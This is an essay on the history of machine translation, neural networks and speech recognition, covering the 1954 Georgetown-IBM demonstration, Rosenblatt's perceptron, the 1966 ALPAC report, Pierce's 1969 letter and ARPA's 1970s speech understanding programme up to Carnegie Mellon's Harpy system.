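# Machine translation, neural networks and speech recognition after they were written off

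## Three research fields and what was promised for them

Machine translation, neural networks and automatic speech recognition became fields of computer research in the late 1940s and the 1950s. Between 1966 and 1976 each lost funding, standing or both, after its early promises had failed and critics had argued that continuing with the same methods would not help. All three later succeeded, and a phone that translates a spoken sentence into text in another language now relies on all of them.

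Machine translation is the translation of text from one human language to another by a program, without human editing. The historian John Hutchins, in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell*, dates its beginning to a letter that Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation wrote to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in March 1947. The earliest systems were large bilingual dictionaries with some rules for word order. American and Soviet groups worked mostly on scientific and technical documents in Russian and English, for a small readership that would accept crude translations to get them quickly.

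Speech recognition is the conversion of spoken words to text by a machine. In the 1950s, machines could do this for a handful of words spoken separately. A neural network is a set of simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. A trainer shows it examples and adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, until it produces the right outputs, rather than programming it for its task in the ordinary way. The early builders of neural networks wanted machines that could recognise patterns, and many also wanted a model of the brain.

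Funding for the three fields was largely military, and it came from so few sponsors that one changing its mind could end most of the work in a field. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, reports that military agencies supplied about 80 percent of all US federal research and development funding in the 1950s, and that the US Navy paid for the best-known early neural network. Defence and intelligence agencies also funded machine translation. Speech recognition, by contrast, began at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, and the defence research agency ARPA became a large sponsor only in the 1970s.

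### The digit recogniser of 1952

The oldest of the three demonstrations came with the smallest claim. *Automatic Recognition of Spoken Digits* (Davis, Biddulph and Balashek, 1952) described a Bell Labs circuit that recognised the ten digits at telephone quality, spoken at normal speed by one person, with 97 to 99 percent accuracy. *A brief history of speech recognition*, published by Soniox, which sells speech recognition software, describes the machine as a relay rack as tall as a person and full of vacuum tubes. It was not a computer in the modern sense.

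The circuit split the sound into two frequency bands and counted how often the signal in each band crossed zero, which gives a rough measure of its main frequency. Each spoken digit thus became a two-dimensional pattern. Davis, Biddulph and Balashek had built in one standard pattern per digit, and the machine picked the standard closest to the new pattern.

Time called the device "Audrey", an "electronic telephone girl", and reported that it flashed numbered lights to show its answer. The 97 to 99 percent accuracy figure did not cover other voices, other words or speech without pauses. Each new speaker required a fresh analysis and an adjustment of the circuit. More than twenty years later another Bell Labs paper, *A Speaker-Independent Digit-Recognition System*, reported that many word recognisers still performed radically worse when they had not been tuned to the speaker.

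### The translation demonstration of 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed English translations. Leon Dostert of Georgetown University, who had set up the interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, had proposed the experiment to IBM. His colleague Paul Garvin did the linguistic work. The system had six rules and 250 dictionary entries, some only stems or endings.

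In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins reconstructs how the system worked. Each dictionary entry held at most two English equivalents and a few code numbers. One code selected the rule to apply, and the codes on neighbouring entries determined which equivalent to print and in what order. For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle". Its code triggered a check of the next entry, the ending *-a*, and a code on that ending selected "angle". The ending's own code then placed "of" in front, and the printer produced "of angle".

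The codes did not mark words as nouns or verbs, or identify the subject of a sentence. The program could translate one verb as either "appears" or "constitutes". In a sentence about the science of oxygen compounds, it chose "constitutes" because of a code on "compounds", the word before the verb, although the subject was "science". Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery". The name Vladimir carried a different code, so the program chose "appears" in "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning".

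The organisers had chosen all sixty or so sentences in advance and built the dictionary to fit them. The sentences included no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses. The program did compute its output, so the demonstration was not quite a fake. With a larger vocabulary, the program could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same few patterns, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes." But the dictionary entries for the sentences on politics or military affairs were of little use for any others. Fluent output on such a sample was almost no evidence of how well the program would translate a page of Russian that nobody had prepared.

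Dostert conceded in IBM's *701 Translator* (1954), the press release for the event, that one could not yet put in a Russian book and take out an English one, and he called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights. But he predicted that in "five, perhaps three years" electronic translation might well be a fact in important areas of several languages, and he estimated that a hundred rules might cover scientific and technical writing in general. The release advertised a speed of two and a half lines per second, but this was the printer's rated speed. Further down, it gives the translation rate as one sentence every six or seven seconds.

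Newspapers repeated the date but left out some of the caution. *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954), a front-page article in the *New York Times*, reported the 250-word limit and added that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store.

The demonstration succeeded in attracting funds. The Central Intelligence Agency, paying through the National Science Foundation, gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million. The enlarged team studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it. In 1966 ALPAC, the government's advisory committee on machine translation, compared later systems' raw output on ordinary text with the polished sentences from the demonstration. Hutchins faults the committee for ignoring how artificial those sentences were.

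### The perceptron announcement of 1958

Frank Rosenblatt, a research psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, gave the name perceptron to a trainable classifier that adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes the layout. Light sensors feed a layer of "association units" through fixed connections, which Rosenblatt typically wired at random. Each association unit passes its activity v on to a response unit through an adjustable weight w, and the response unit switches on when

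w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ ≥ θ,

where θ is the threshold. Under the training rule that Rosenblatt published in 1960, someone compares the answer with the correct one. If the unit stayed off when it should have switched on, the weights on its active inputs go up by a small amount; if it switched on wrongly, they go down; if it was right, they stay as they are.

When the Navy presented the perceptron to the press in July 1958, the machine had not yet been built. Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network* places the demonstration at the US Weather Bureau in Washington on 7 July, with a five-ton IBM 704 computer simulating the network. The simulated perceptron learned to tell squares on the left of its field of view from squares on the right. It did learn from examples, but only in a narrow way, because similarity between two images depended on how much they overlapped on the sensors.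 Olazaran points out that it could not have told triangles from squares if the experimenters had scattered both shapes, at about the same size, over both sides.

The sponsor's claims went well beyond that result. The Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958) said the concept of a system "capable of perceiving, recognizing and identifying its surroundings without any human training or control" had been "successfully demonstrated and proven". It added that the responses would in time come to stand for classes such as triangles, clouds, trees and people. The *New Yorker* called the perceptron "the first serious rival to the human brain ever devised".

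Rosenblatt later complained that the popular press had fallen on the story like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". His complaint was fair as far as the headlines went, one of which promised a Frankenstein monster. But extravagant claims also appeared in the Navy's newsletter, and Rosenblatt himself wrote in 1959 of a machine "capable of having original ideas". Marshall Yovits, who handled the funding at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that the office had welcomed the coverage because a government body needs press releases to keep public support.

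The hardware, the Mark I perceptron, followed at the end of the decade. It filled a room and had 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units. Motor-driven electrical controls set its weights.

### From promise to everyday use

The table sets out what followed. Several of the dates mark the middle of a gradual change.

| | Machine translation | Neural networks | Speech recognition |
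|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | 1954: Georgetown-IBM demonstration | 1958: perceptron presentation | 1952: Bell Labs digit recogniser |
| Critical verdict | 1966: ALPAC report | 1969: Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* | 1969: open letter by John Pierce of Bell Labs |
| Loss of support | From 1966, for over a decade in the US | Late 1960s to mid-1980s | About 1970 at Bell Labs; 1976 at ARPA |
| First methods that worked | 1970s: hand-written rules, for limited uses; from about 1990: statistics drawn from translated texts | 1986: backpropagation, a way to train networks of several layers | 1970s and 1980s: hidden Markov models, a statistical method |
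| Everyday use | Late 1990s, on the web | 2010s, within speech and translation services among others | 1990s, by telephone and in dictation; 2010s, on phones |

A modest claim did not protect speech recognition. *On the Recognition of Isolated Digits From a Large Telephone Customer Population* (1983), a Bell Labs paper, described the laboratory's research on the subject as "close to a decade" old, which left out its machine of 1952. *Recent Developments in the Application of Hidden Markov Models* (Juang, Rabiner and colleagues, 1985) reported tests on the same ten digits, now with a wide range of speakers. The error rate was at least comparable to that of the best recognisers that worked by matching stored patterns, as the 1952 circuit had.

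Only particular methods and laboratories lost support. Machine translation research continued in Canada, France and Germany, and the US Air Force installed a translation system called Systran in 1970. Artificial intelligence as a whole kept growing. According to Communications of the ACM, the field's special interest group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society of computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978.

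### Write-offs and overcorrections

A write-off is a judgment by funders or fellow researchers that a field or method is not worth pursuing. Many write-offs are correct. An overcorrection is a loss of confidence or support greater than the evidence at the time justified.

Critics may conclude more than their evidence supports. For example, a committee might test four translation programs, find them all worse than human translators and conclude that no program will ever do the job. Comparing the critics' conclusions with their data reveals this error. Alternatively, the verdict may be fair, but readers may take it further than the critics did. ALPAC saw no need for more investment in machine translation, but according to Hutchins it also recommended machine aids for translators and continued support for basic research in computational linguistics. A sponsor who took the report as a reason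 to drop those as well would have overcorrected, whether or not the report was right. Detecting this error requires comparing the critics' conclusions with what funders and researchers then did.

A field's later success does not by itself show that an earlier pessimistic forecast was wrong. Suppose a panel in 1966 gives a field a 10 percent chance of producing a useful product within ten years. A product that arrives after twenty-five years is no evidence against that forecast, and one that arrives after eight is only weak evidence against it, because about one in ten such forecasts should be followed by a useful product within the ten years.

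The available means may also have changed in between. The 1954 translation program ran in a fast memory of 2,048 words of 36 bits, roughly nine kilobytes. The statistical methods of the 1990s drew on large collections of texts paired with their translations, which Hutchins (2010) notes in *Machine Translation* were increasingly available by then. A critic in the 1960s could be right that the existing methods would not succeed and that another million dollars would mostly buy more dictionary codes, even if the field later succeeded with different methods.

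Later success counts against a critic who said the goal was impossible, because a single working system refutes that claim. It also counts against a critic who knew of the eventual solution and dismissed it. Neural networks are harder to judge on the second point, because Rosenblatt was already studying networks with more than one layer of adjustable connections, the kind that later worked, though Olazaran describes that part of the research as more a programme than a result.

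## What the ALPAC report found about machine translation

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel came closest among the early critics of machine translation to saying that the goal was impossible. A logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, he had started work on the problem at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1951, when hardly anyone else spent even half their time on it. In late 1958 he visited most of the American research groups. In *Report on the State of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1959) told the US Office of Naval Research that fully automatic, high-quality translation was an unreasonable aim. A year later, in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) called it unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". By high quality he meant the work of an average qualified translator.

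### "The box was in the pen"

*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) supports the claim with a four-sentence story. A little boy called John looks for his toy box, finds it and is very happy. The third sentence is "The box was in the pen." Suppose that *pen* has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. An English reader understands it as the playpen without noticing the ambiguity. A program translating into French has to choose, because *plume* fits only the writing tool.

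Grammar can't settle which pen is meant, since both are nouns that can follow "in the". Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a machine could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for a reader who already knows a good deal. The reader of the story knows roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are, but the text never gives their sizes, so processing more of it doesn't help the machine. Lists of related words fail too. A program that chose the writing tool whenever *inkstand* appeared nearby would correctly interpret "The pen was in the inkstand" but would misread "The inkstand was in the pen".

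Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested giving the machine the knowledge. He said that it would then need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, and he called the idea "utterly chimerical". Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People don't store all these facts but infer them when needed. A machine would therefore need a way to draw the right inference at the right moment, and he knew of no serious proposal for doing this.

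Bar-Hillel's example shows that a program without knowledge of the world will sometimes fail where any reader would succeed. But his standard was the average translator, who makes other mistakes. If sentences like the one about the pen are rare enough, a machine could get all of them wrong and still make fewer errors per page than a person. His argument therefore depends on how often such sentences occur. He admitted that he had no idea, and he was ready to believe that some whole scientific articles contain none.

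The word "altogether" is also stronger than his argument supports, because his premise was only that nobody had yet proposed a workable scheme. Elsewhere in the survey he doubted that machines would ever translate consistently well unless they could learn "in a sophisticated sense", which left the possibility open.

Bar-Hillel's argument about the pace of progress was stronger. A Russian sentence of twenty words might allow tens of thousands of combinations of English words. A program that settled all but four of the words, and left three possible translations for each of those, would cut the number to about eighty. He expected the remaining work to take many times the effort already spent, even though the program had eliminated nearly all the combinations.

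He advised having people correct the machine's output, which is called postediting, instead of waiting for full automation. He thought commercial centres working this way had a serious chance of appearing within a few years. He warned against having the machine print the most frequent translation of each doubtful word, because the result would read smoothly and its mistakes would be hard to notice.

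### A committee with a practical question

By the mid-1960s the US Air Force was running a translation service of roughly the kind Bar-Hillel had recommended, and a government committee, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), was examining its costs. The Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had funded machine translation research for about a decade and wanted advice on what to do next. ALPAC first met in April 1964 and published its report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines*, in November 1966.

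John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee. The other members who signed the report were the psychologist John Carroll and the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger, both of Harvard, the linguist Eric Hamp of Chicago, David Hays of the RAND Corporation and Alan Perlis of the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Hutchins (1996) points out in *ALPAC* that Hays and Oettinger had both worked on machine translation and had lost faith in it. The committee also took evidence from active researchers, including Paul Garvin, the linguist behind the 1954 demonstration.

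The committee held that an agency could justify paying for such research either as challenging science relevant to its mission or as development that clearly promised to bring early savings, improve performance or meet an operational need. Early in its inquiry, it concluded that most of the money had been spent for the second, practical reason, and it judged the work on that basis from then on. This was fair to the sponsors, who wanted to read Russian documents. But it meant that a program counted as a failure if it produced bad English, even if linguists had learned a lot about grammar from it.

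The committee then defined machine translation as going by algorithm from machine-readable text to *useful* text in another language, with no human translation or editing. It claimed that nobody had achieved this for general scientific text, that there was no predictable prospect of it, and that the United States had no pressing need for it. The evidence for these three claims varied greatly in quality.

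### Whether useful machine translation existed

The committee printed four recent systems' translations of parts of a Russian article on space biology. The program from Bunker-Ramo, a computer company, gave alternatives for the reader to choose between, such as "onion/bow" in a list of plants. Another, from Computer Concepts, left many Russian words untranslated in capitals and rendered "guinea pigs" as "sea SVINKI". The Georgetown system, running at a European research centre in Italy, called them "maritime piglets". The Air Force's system got the guinea pigs right but translated cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics".

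As the committee acknowledged, a patient reader can work most of this out. The American Institutes for Research, a contractor, had measured how much was lost in the process. It gave readers the same Russian documents in three forms: the Air Force system's raw output, the same output after postediting, and a human translation. The table compares the performance of readers of the two machine versions with that of readers of the human translation.

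| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, postedited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, postedited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

The losses are substantial, though perhaps smaller than one would expect from the samples. In the earth sciences, postediting barely improved comprehension.

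Carroll ran a more careful experiment for the committee. He took 144 sentences from a Russian book about machines and thought, each translated three times by people and three times by machines. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian rated the translations for intelligibility from 1 to 9, and no rater saw two versions of the same sentence. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. On Carroll's scale, a 5 meant that the general idea of a sentence became clear only after considerable study.

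To check fidelity, he then showed the raters a careful translation of each original sentence and asked how much it added to what they had already understood. These scores matched the intelligibility scores almost perfectly, and eighteen other raters who could read scientific Russian ranked the translations much the same way. Every human translation was clearly better on average than every machine translation, although some machine sentences scored better than some human ones. This is the report's best evidence on the quality of raw machine output in the mid-1960s.

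The committee was also unimpressed by postedited machine translation. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio employed 43 people to produce about 100,000 words a day, and the average document took 109 days, or 44 if it had high priority. The computer translated more than 7,500 words an hour, but documents then waited in queues for postediting and for staff to assemble the pages with their figures and equations. These two steps made up over 70 percent of the cost. Outside contractors took about 75 days for a document of average length. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that sent work to specialists translating part-time at home, guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

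The Air Force's postedited translations cost $36 per thousand Russian words, excluding overheads. Its own staff translators cost $40 and its contractors $33. The committee mistakenly wrote that the Joint Publications Research Service could do the same work for less than half the price. The service charged $16 per thousand *English* words, and the committee itself estimated that a thousand Russian words make 1,350 English ones. The comparable price is therefore $21.60, which is still about 40 percent less than the Air Force's figure.

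Seven editors ranked five of the service's translations against five from the Air Force for quality. The service's translations ranked higher, and the committee reported this in its main text without qualification, but according to an appendix the difference was not statistically significant. One of the Air Force's five was an unedited draft by a human translator, which nearly all the editors ranked last.

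In the committee's trial of postediting, 23 translators each translated one Russian passage and corrected a machine translation of another. Eight found postediting harder than translating, eight found it easier, six saw no difference and one was in between. They averaged 8.7 words a minute on both tasks, but the four fastest translators produced about a third less when postediting, while the four slowest produced more than a third more. The machine might therefore have been quite useful to an agency with slow translators.

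Hutchins complains that the committee played down such results and quoted at length a translator, R. T. Beyer, who had hated the work. Beyer had written in *Physics Today* that editing took him at least as long as translating from scratch. The complaint is reasonable, since the committee gave Beyer more space in its main text than it gave its own trial.

The claim that no useful system existed also had a counterexample. Titus (1967), in *The Nebulous Future of Machine Translation*, reported that scientists at the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee were reading machine translations without any postediting. They disliked the grammar but valued the speed. Oak Ridge translated only about 200,000 words a year, roughly what the Air Force's machine handled in two days, so a claim that almost no useful machine translation existed would have been accurate.

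### What raw output cost its readers

Raw output was cheap to produce, and the committee accepted that a large enough saving would justify giving it to readers. It tested this with a formula:

S = H − M − W × N × (m − h)

S is the saving from using raw machine output, in dollars per thousand Russian words. H is the cost of human translation, and M is the cost of raw machine output. W is the cost of an hour of a reader's time, N is the number of readers, and m and h are the hours one reader needs for a thousand words of the machine version and the human version.

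The committee put the cost of a human translation at $21.60, the cost of raw machine output at $7.63 and a reader's time at $10 an hour. It assumed that raw output took 0.16 hours to read and a human translation 0.08. Raw output therefore saves $13.97, minus 80 cents for each reader's extra time. It still saves 37 cents with 17 readers but loses 43 cents with 18. Hutchins rounds the break-even point to 20 readers, which is closer to the right answer because the committee made an arithmetic error. It divided a salary of $12,000 by 220 working days and got $60 a day instead of $54.55. Correcting this moves the break-even point to about 19 readers.

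One agency told the committee that it made 175 copies of about 90 percent of its translations. With 175 readers, raw machine output loses $126 per thousand words. The committee applied its formula to a hypothetical agency that needed 11 million words of Russian translated each year. The loss on the widely copied documents comes to about $1.25 million a year.

Nearly all of that loss comes from the assumption that raw output takes twice as long to read. That figure came from Carroll's raters, who timed themselves both reading and rating isolated sentences in random order. The tests on whole documents had found readers only 21 percent slower. Using 21 percent instead raises the break-even point to between 66 and 83 readers, depending on whether the figure refers to speed or time, and reduces the imaginary agency's loss to between about $150,000 and $230,000 a year.

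Human translation is still cheaper at 175 readers if all 175 people read their copies. The committee worried that agencies were translating documents nobody read, and a document with 175 copies and 40 actual readers would have been cheaper as raw machine output. But the formula counts only reading time and leaves out the cost of misunderstandings, which could easily outweigh a few dollars per thousand words. The committee presented its estimates "with diffidence", and the break-even point is no more reliable than those estimates.

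### Whether any was in prospect

The committee had much less evidence for its pessimism about the future. After the four samples, it printed some of the hand-picked sentences from the 1954 demonstration and invited readers to notice that the older output was more readable. Hutchins calls this perhaps a major flaw in its method. The later systems were translating an article that nobody had prepared for them, and two of the four were still experimental prototypes, which the committee did not mention. The comparison is worthless as evidence that the field had gone backwards. But the committee partly acknowledged the problem, describing the 1954 sentences as "simple, or selected" and calling such early results "deceptively encouraging".

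Otherwise the report relied on testimony. Garvin, by then at Bunker-Ramo, and J. C. R. Licklider of IBM said they would not advise their companies to set up a machine translation service, even one with postediting. Victor Yngve, who ran the MIT project, agreed that raw output served no useful purpose and that postediting was probably uneconomical, but he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and affordable. He wrote that the basic knowledge was missing and that it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would find it.

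The ALPAC committee said that nobody could rule out a sudden success in machine translation, but that one was very unlikely. This forecast covered only the near future, unlike Bar-Hillel's "altogether", and most of the people closest to the work shared it.

The committee had no measurement of how fast the systems were improving. Carroll had tested three translations only once. Government research administrators told Titus that the Air Force's system had improved continually since 1964 and that the committee had ignored more recent information. Titus considered the age of the data the report's basic weakness. Repeating Carroll's test on newer output would have shown whether the system had improved.

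### Whether any was needed

The committee devoted more pages to the demand for translation than to the machines. "There is no emergency in the field of translation," it wrote. In a sample of papers listed in *Physics Abstracts*, 76 percent were in English. Studies suggested that scientists could learn to read Russian in their own field in 200 hours or less. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation, and the American translation industry employed fewer than 5,000 people, many of them part-time. The committee was puzzled that anyone would spend large sums on mechanising such a small industry.

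The administrators who spoke to Titus disputed that there was a surplus of translators. The committee had counted about 500 people on the rolls of the employment service in Washington. Some were freelancers who could not take a full-time post, some were immigrants on visitors' visas, and others were bilingual people whom nobody had tested on technical documents. The Air Force had advertised nationwide for two translators and filled neither post. Two vacancies are not enough to show a shortage, but the count of 500 clearly overstated the supply of translators.

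Hutchins raises a more fundamental objection, that the committee looked only at translation from Russian into English for American scientists and government agencies. It ignored commerce, industry and every country where people could not rely on English. This narrow scope was defensible, since three American agencies had asked for advice about their own spending, but it could not support a verdict on machine translation in general.

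The committee also measured demand at the price of human translation. It knew of a programme that offered free translations and received five times as many requests as it could meet, but it dismissed this evidence because people will always want more of something free. That is true, and it was a sound reason not to hire more translators. However, people had always hoped that machine translation would become very cheap, and at a very low price the unmet requests would have mattered.

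The committee found no pressing need for machine translation, and much of the case against further spending depended on this. It wrote that its attitude might have been different if it had found such a need, but that it was wise to press on with the research "in the name of science".

### What the committee recommended

ALPAC recommended spending in two areas. The first was computational linguistics, the study of language with the help of computers, which it wanted agencies to support as a science without asking for practical results. It listed experiments in translation, "with machine aids or without", among the topics to support. The second was improving translation as people then practised it, through better ways to measure quality, studies of delays, faster methods for human translators and better reference works.

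The committee was enthusiastic about machine aids. At a West German military translation agency in Mannheim, translators using ordinary dictionaries took 66 percent longer on average than those given the kind of glossary a computer could print, listing the technical terms in their text. The glossary users also made a third fewer errors. The test involved four translators, far fewer than the postediting trial, and the committee did not know what the system cost to run. It nevertheless rated the quality of machine-aided translation "excellent" and estimated its cost at $310,000 for 11 million words, compared with $400,000 for postedited machine output.

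The report's most often repeated figure is the "some $20 million" that the government had spent over ten years on machine translation and closely related subjects. Hutchins puts spending on American machine translation research nearer $12 to 13 million. Items he can name, including three conferences, a British research group, a linguistics project in Pennsylvania and ALPAC itself, account for about $1.6 million of the difference. The rest depends on an estimate that up to two-thirds of the Air Force's $9.6 million went on developing computer equipment. He accepts that the return was poor on either figure.

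The committee's page of recommendations lists computational linguistics first. In his account, Hutchins lists only the nine proposals for improving translation and mistakenly says that the recommendations left out every kind of language processing by computer. The page gave no budget for computational linguistics, but a covering letter of July 1966 from Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy's committee on science and public policy, quoted Pierce as asking for $2.5 to 3 million a year, divided among four or five centres. Pierce wanted the work done on a large scale because experiments with "miniature models of language" had proved seriously deceptive.

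This was more than the government's average yearly spending on machine translation and all related work. Titus doubted that there were enough computational linguists to staff the centres. Brooks explained that the request came from a fear that sponsors who read the report on its own might end their support for computational linguistics as well.

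## The case against speech recognition and the ARPA programme of 1971 to 1976

Three years after the ALPAC report, the committee's chairman, John Pierce, wrote a letter of his own about speech recognition. "Whither Speech Recognition?" filled three pages of the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* in 1969 and was much ruder than the committee's report.

### Pierce's letter

The letter's abstract, which IEEE (2021) reproduces on a slide, is fairly mild. Pierce wrote there that general-purpose speech recognition "seems far away", that special-purpose recognition is "severely limited", and that people in the field should ask themselves what they can expect to accomplish. Liberman (2010), in *Fred Jelinek*, quotes the harsher passages. In these, Pierce wrote that the field attracted funders in the way that schemes for turning water into gasoline or extracting gold from the sea do. He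 wrote that "to sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour", and thought the glamour blinded the researchers as much as their sponsors.

Besides the insults, Pierce made an argument about how people understand speech. He held that listeners have a general sense of what a conversation is about and guess much of the rest, rather than picking out each sound or even each word. In one of his examples, summarised by Furui (2015) in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, native English speakers on a noisy train can follow a conversation that foreigners with fluent English can't. The same sound reaches both groups, so the difference must lie in what they know. Pierce concluded that a "general phonetic typewriter", a machine that types whatever anyone says to it, was "simply impossible" unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English.

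Pierce's argument is much like Bar-Hillel's about translation and has the same gap. People use knowledge to fill in what they can't hear, but a machine might fill in most of it with much less. Someone who misses the end of "He signed the letter with a fountain..." can supply the word from having met the phrase before, without knowing anything about writing instruments. Nobody in 1969 knew how much of ordinary speech a machine could recover by guessing from familiar phrases.

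Pierce also objected to the field's methods. He said most of its researchers behaved like "mad inventors" or "untrustworthy engineers", building elaborate systems on a personal inspiration or on rules they had never tested. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment", because a typical system did very little or failed in some obscure way, and its builders learned nothing definite.

He put the best results at about 95 percent accuracy, for small vocabularies and few speakers, and saw no economic use for them. A figure like this is also hard to interpret without knowing the task. Recognising ten digits spoken by the person the machine was tuned to is much easier than recognising a hundred words spoken by strangers, and a machine could score 95 percent on either task. Laboratories couldn't tell whose machine was better unless they tested them on the same recordings.

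Pierce was a senior research executive at Bell Labs and could act on his opinion there. According to Furui, Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research because it was judged pointless. The work resumed some years later under Itakura, a researcher on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT. According to the Bell Labs paper of 1983, this research was "close to a decade" old, which would put the restart in about 1973 or 1974.

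The letter's effect elsewhere is less clear. Liberman considers it even more devastating than the ALPAC report. He says most other American groups either stayed out of the field or kept to very limited problems, such as recognising small vocabularies of separate words from a known speaker. But ARPA and IBM both started large projects on continuous speech within three years of the letter, so it can't have put off every sponsor. In 1977, Lea wrote in *Contributions of Speech Science to the Technology of Man-Machine Voice Interactions* that the letter had left the field in a "defensive posture", which seems closer to the truth.

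### A draft reply from Stanford

John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford University's artificial intelligence laboratory, had a draft reply to Pierce in his computer files by 29 November 1969. The draft is unfinished, with dots in place of Pierce's job title and the full name of the ALPAC committee. McCarthy presumably wrote it, but it is unclear whether he ever published a version. The journal printed a letter by Lea on the evaluation of speech recognition work in 1970.

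McCarthy thought Pierce was disingenuous in presenting the letter as an appeal to researchers. Pierce had already closed down work at his own laboratory, and the letter's style suggested that he was writing for the people who funded such research elsewhere. But McCarthy conceded much of the scientific argument. He agreed that speakers often leave out sounds and that transcribing speech into standard English often requires understanding it. He also agreed that experimental results were often obscure, and that the experimenters were often to blame.

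His main defence was that many uses didn't require a general phonetic typewriter. Nobody yet knew how much English a machine could transcribe from sounds and grammar alone, and even a rough phonetic transcript might be readable. When a person speaks directly to a computer, the program may be able to tell as well as any human listener which messages would make sense. For example, a program waiting for a chess move can rule out nearly everything else without any general knowledge of the world.

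Pierce had also dismissed the need for spoken commands because keyboards worked well enough, and he compared using speech to driving a car with a bridle and reins. McCarthy answered that most people talk four to ten times as fast as they type.

Existing programs could recognise 100 words in real time with 95 percent accuracy on a PDP-10, a large laboratory computer, but McCarthy said in the draft that this was not good enough. He thought useful results might come with a tenfold gain in computing, a screen showing users the words the machine had recognised, and a few more years' work on the programs. Even then, he expected them only for limited purposes, such as giving commands to a shared computer. Pierce had left open whether limited applications could pay, so the two men disagreed more about what was worth funding than about what was possible.

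### The targets of 1971

Lawrence Roberts, the head of ARPA's computing office, was more ambitious than either of them. The National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* reports that he started a speech understanding programme in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. Bill Woods of the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) described how it began in Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975). Roberts asked a group of experts whether they could build a system in three years that handled 10,000 words from any number of speakers, in real time and with background noise. After a couple of days they told him they couldn't, but would have a good chance with five years and reasonable objectives.

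The group included the AI researcher Allen Newell and J. C. R. Licklider, one of ALPAC's sceptical witnesses. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* lists the main targets they set. The system had to accept connected speech, without pauses between words, from many speakers. It needed a vocabulary of 1,000 words but could restrict users to one subject and an artificial grammar. Semantic errors, in which the system misunderstood what a sentence meant, had to stay below 10 percent. Hearing "a" as "the" would not count as a semantic error if the system still did what the user wanted.

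These restrictions put McCarthy's defence into practice, though there is no evidence that the group had read his draft. The group also took Pierce's point about context seriously. Early in the programme, researchers had people try to identify speech sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in a recording. Without help from grammar or meaning, the readers made errors on about a quarter of the sounds, even though they could name several candidates for a sound.

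In a second experiment, a computer listed the vocabulary words that fitted such a partial description, and the readers judged which of them made sense together. They identified 96 percent of the words. Nearly all the remaining errors were confusions between "a" and "the".

Woods found this encouraging because it meant that grammar and meaning could make up for what the sound left uncertain. But the readers were people, who already had the intelligence that Pierce said a machine would need. The experiment confirmed his premise but did not show how much of that intelligence a program could do without.

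ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years, and Roberts intended to follow this with another five. The main contractors were Carnegie Mellon University, BBN, the System Development Corporation, the Stanford Research Institute and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

### How Harpy worked

The most successful system, Harpy, came from Carnegie Mellon, where Reddy and his colleagues had decided to build a series of throw-away systems and learn from each. Hearsay-I, which they demonstrated in 1972, used knowledge of the task, such as the position on a chess board, to reject unlikely interpretations. It got 7 percent of words wrong in chess but averaged 45 percent over a wide range of tasks. Across those tasks, it made at least one error in 69 percent of sentences. Dragon, a 1974 system based on a hidden Markov model, made errors in 51 percent of sentences but was five to ten times slower.

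Bruce Lowerre compared the two designs to find out which features mattered, and combined the best of both in Harpy. His 1976 thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, describes a single network that contained all the system's knowledge of the language.

One can think of the network as built in three stages. The first is a map of the permitted sentences, in which each link is a word and each route from start to finish is a sentence. Next, a small network of pronunciations replaces each word, with branches where speakers pronounce it differently. Finally, rules add the changes that occur when people run words together, as when "did you" comes out as "didja". Every route through the finished network is one way of pronouncing one permitted sentence. Harpy's builders compiled the network in advance, so the program didn't have to consult separate grammar rules or a dictionary during recognition.

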